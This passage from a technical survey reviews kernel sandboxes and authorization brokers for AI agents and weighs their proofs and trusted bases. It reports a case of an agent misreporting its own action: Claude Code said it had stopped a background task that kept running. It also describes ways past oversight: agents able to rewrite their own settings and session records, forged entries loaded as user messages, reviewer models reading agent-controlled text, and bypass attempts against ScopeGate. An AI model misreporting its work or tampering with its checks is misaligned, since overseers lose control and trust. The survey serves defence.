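In ten checks of file access, network access and resource limits, Sandlock allowed or refused each action as its policy required. These checks confirm that the basic rules work, but they don't amount to a search for ways around them. The trusted computing base includes the Linux kernel, the supervisor and the harness that sets the policy. Sandlock doesn't control what data permitted programs pass to each other. If one stage of a task may read a secret and pass its output to a stage with network access, the second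 stage can send the secret out.

Some rules depend on what happened earlier, such as requiring an agent to run the tests before it commits code. *ActPlane* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) enforces such rules in the Linux kernel using eBPF, which runs small programs inside the kernel. It attaches labels to processes, files and network addresses, and passes them along as programs start other programs or exchange data. A commit made by a script therefore falls under the same rule as one the agent makes directly.

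Zheng and colleagues tested ActPlane on 190 recorded coding traces, some of which broke a project's rules. With ActPlane, the agent reached the correct outcome in 75.8% of the traces, compared with 45% to 49% for three defenses that check individual tool calls. Those defenses caught almost nothing when the forbidden action was hidden behind a harmless-looking file. The score also counts whether the agent corrected itself after reading ActPlane's explanation, so it doesn't measure containment alone. Without explanations, ActPlane's kernel checks scored 53.7%.

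A second experiment is closer to a test of containment. An unprotected agent did something unsafe in 106 of 361 workplace and personal-assistant tasks. ActPlane stopped 78 of these (74%). The 28 it missed involved harmful messages, harmful file contents, or changes inside services such as databases, which its hooks don't observe. It also intervened in 16% of the tasks that were already safe.

When a rule matches, ActPlane can block the operation before it happens or kill the program responsible afterwards. Killing the program comes too late to prevent the effect, so only blocking supports a claim that forbidden effects never occur. Rules that name a program also have the weakness that Wang and Zheng describe. A rule about Git doesn't apply to a different program that does the same job, although ActPlane still detects that program's file writes and connections.

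Zheng and colleagues' trusted computing base consists of the kernel engine and the policy loaded before the agent starts. They leave out the compiler that translates rules for the kernel, arguing that its bugs could weaken only the agent's own rules. But the compiler also translates the initial policy, so it seems to belong in the trusted computing base too. *Agent-Warden* (2026), which describes another eBPF tool for agents, lists the Linux kernel, eBPF's verifier and runtime, and the program that loads the tool as trusted. The verifier checks that an eBPF program uses memory safely and finishes, but not that it enforces the intended policy.

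*ClawLess* (Lu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) makes the more pessimistic assumption that agents can mount sophisticated attacks and will eventually turn malicious. Developers write policies as logical formulas, and a solver checks whether a proposed configuration satisfies them. For example, a downloaded script must never have more rights than the agent that runs it. A compiler turns the policies into rules about system calls, the requests programs make to the kernel. Small programs in the kernel and gVisor, a protective layer between programs and the Linux kernel, enforce these rules.

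Lu and colleagues describe the policies as formally verified, but the verification covers the configuration, not the software that enforces it. The compiler relies on a table that matches system calls to permissions. Linux has several calls that do nearly the same thing, and some that read from one place and write to another in a single step, so one missing entry could leave a gap in enforcement. ClawLess also assumes that gVisor and the hardware have no vulnerabilities, although Lu and colleagues acknowledge that no software or hardware is free of them. They report no experiments.

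*Tether* (2026) describes a system that runs a command on a temporary copy-on-write layer of the file system instead of predicting what it will do. The system records the command's system calls, infers from them what the command did, such as copying a file or uploading data, and applies a policy to those effects. This works well for file changes, which software can discard. A message can't be recalled once it has left the machine, so network traffic has to be checked before it is sent.

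### Tests, proofs about models and proofs about code

Even with a full description of a call, the broker can admit it wrongly. The theorem needs each predicate φ to satisfy:

φ(a) is true implies Req(a) ⊆ P, for every argument a

ScopeGate's early mistake with payment amounts violated this condition, as did the MCP file server that confused two folders with similar names. Tests, proofs about a mathematical model and proofs about code all give evidence that a predicate is correct, but each covers something different.

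Mellafe Zuvic ran 48 prepared attempts to bypass ScopeGate, including disguised account names and unusual numbers, and ScopeGate blocked them all. Another model then attacked it for 40 rounds and received the reason for each refusal. ScopeGate blocked all 29 unauthorized calls that the model proposed. The prepared tests had exposed the mistake with payment amounts in the earlier version, but they can't rule out a similar mistake on an input that nobody thought to include.

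A proof about a model covers every input to that model, but the running software may behave differently. Santos-Grueiro's Lean model of commit-time authorization measures time in whole ticks and counts the final tick as valid, while the software measures nanoseconds and excludes the limit itself. The difference may be harmless, but no proof connects the model to the software. *PerMIT*, the paper on agents' long-term memory, has the same gap between its model and any deployed harness. It also separates results that Lean has checked from those proved only on paper, including some about starting mid-run.

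Proving properties of the code itself removes much of the gap between a proof and a running system. In *Agenra* (2026), compiled Lean code checks an agent's calls. Some of the proofs are about the functions that run, and others are about companion models. The proofs don't cover tool descriptions, message transport, the compiler or any effects a tool hides. A correct function could therefore approve the wrong action if a tool's description is incorrect.

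*Enforcement of In-Kernel Stateful Security Policies via eBPF* (2026) brings a similar approach to the kernel. Its system, BPFence, turns a policy into a monitor, a small program that tracks events and determines which to allow. A proof shows that the monitor is correct for the policy, but BPFence then translates the monitor into an eBPF program, and that translation needs its own justification. BPFence also rejects policies that would require the kernel to stop an event it can only observe, so an operator can't mistake a policy that only reports violations for one that prevents them.

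A predicate with correct logic can still give the wrong answer if its facts are false. For example, a rule might permit an action only if a customer has approved it, and injected text might claim that the customer has. In *LEANGUARD* (2026), the host takes such facts from the organization's records and ignores claims in the model's output. It also logs which version of the records each decision relied on. The proof can then guarantee that the rule was applied to those facts, but someone still has to keep the records accurate.

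### Keeping the broker out of the agent's reach

The last premise, monitor integrity, fails if an agent can change the broker's code, settings or records. Li and colleagues found that each of the three coding agents could write its own settings file when users switched approvals off. Gemini CLI could also write its file in a mode that automatically accepts edits. The experiment didn't test whether the agents then used the changed settings.

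Saved sessions are another weak point. When Li and colleagues resumed a session whose record contained a correctly formatted forged entry, each of the three agents loaded it as a message from the user in all eight runs. An attacker needs write access to the saved record, but Claude Code and Codex CLI could rewrite their own records when approvals were off. A system that derives grants from the user's words could therefore derive one from words the agent wrote. The tags that Fei and colleagues attach to user messages would prevent this if the agent can't create a valid tag.

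Claude Code and Codex CLI can also use a model to review proposed actions. Li and colleagues simulated five kinds of failure in each reviewer, and both tools refused the action every time. But the reviewers read text that the agent controls, and Codex CLI stored its reviewer's decisions in a file the agent could write. The experiments didn't include attempts to trick a reviewer into approving something harmful.

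Revoking a right may also not stop work already under way. Claude Code reported that it had stopped a background task, but the underlying process continued. A broker that revokes a right therefore needs the operating system to end the programs using that right.

Untrusted input can sometimes reach the broker through its configuration. *A Security Analysis of the OpenClaw AI Agent Framework* (2026) describes how OpenClaw once passed sandbox settings to its container software without checking them. Settings from an untrusted source could have turned off some of the sandbox's protections. The developers fixed this by adding a 208-line module to validate the settings.

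To prove monitor integrity, an engineer has to identify everything the broker depends on and show that the agent cannot write to any of it. Running the broker in a separate process or under a separate account makes this much simpler. seL4's integrity theorem would cover the memory and kernel objects of a broker running as a separate component, but not a settings file that the broker reads from a folder the agent may edit.

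### What a complete argument would state

A complete argument that an agent can't exceed its rights would specify five things:

- The attacker: which text, files, agents and services the attacker controls, and which parts of the system stay trustworthy.
- The state: everything that affects what a call does or whether it is allowed, including grants, installed tools, file links and remaining budgets.
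- The permitted sources of rights: every way a right can arise, including user approvals, restarts and changes to settings.
- The effects covered: which changes and disclosures count, whether they include those of programs that a call starts, and what the argument excludes, such as timing.
- The link from model to code: the proof or tests that connect the mathematical description to the software that runs.

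The table applies this checklist to some of the main designs. "Tests only" means that no proof connects the design to its code.

| System | Attacker | State | Sources of rights | Effects covered | Link to code |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| seL4 | Any code in a confined component | Kernel state | Fixed policy | Kernel calls, except timing | Proof down to C |
| CapScope | All model output | Grants and context | Trusted Mint | Tool calls, not programs they start | Tests only |
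| Zhang and Zhang's broker | All parts of the agent | Agent, task and enforcement | User's grants | All, by assumption | Absent |
| ScopeGate | All model output | Absent | Operator's policy | Calls to governed tools | Tests only |
| L3M | Any request from an agent | Absent for a whole session | Startup grant and later grants | Files, Git and network | Proofs about running functions |
| Commit-time authorization | Any request, if issuers are honest | Approvals and versions | Signed approvals | Changes at the controlled service | Tests only |
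| LLMbda | All untrusted data | Program, conversation and labels | Absent (it tracks data) | Operations in the program, not real tools | Proof about the interpreter |
| Sandlock | Code in the sandbox | Absent | Host's policy | Files, network and processes | Tests only |
| ActPlane | The confined agent | Labels and rules | Policy loaded at the start | Events at its hooks | Tests only |
| ClawLess | A malicious agent | Permissions over time | Developer's configuration | Mapped system calls | Absent |

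seL4 is the only system that fills every column and has a proof that extends to its code, but its theorems concern programs that use a kernel, not agents that send email or make payments. Among the agent systems, L3M and LLMbda have the closest link between proof and code. The last column matters because a design can be complete on paper without being implemented. SkillFortify's design theorem, for example, describes a sandbox that nobody has built.

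The systems that can follow a command into the programs it starts have no proofs about their code, and the agent systems with such proofs don't cover those programs. An engineer could combine the two by running a verified broker alongside a sandbox. The broker would translate each grant g into a sandbox policy, T(g), and the combination would need a further proof:

effects allowed by T(g) ⊆ effects allowed by g

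If the broker's grant is translated incorrectly into sandbox rules, the broker could correctly approve a test run that may write only to a temporary folder while the sandbox allows writes to the whole project. ClawLess attempts this translation with a table of system calls, but the table has not been proved correct. The grant also has to describe effects in enough detail for the kernel to enforce them. The kernel can limit which addresses a program contacts, but it can't read the payment amount in an encrypted request to a bank. A broker that can interpret payment requests still has to check the amount.
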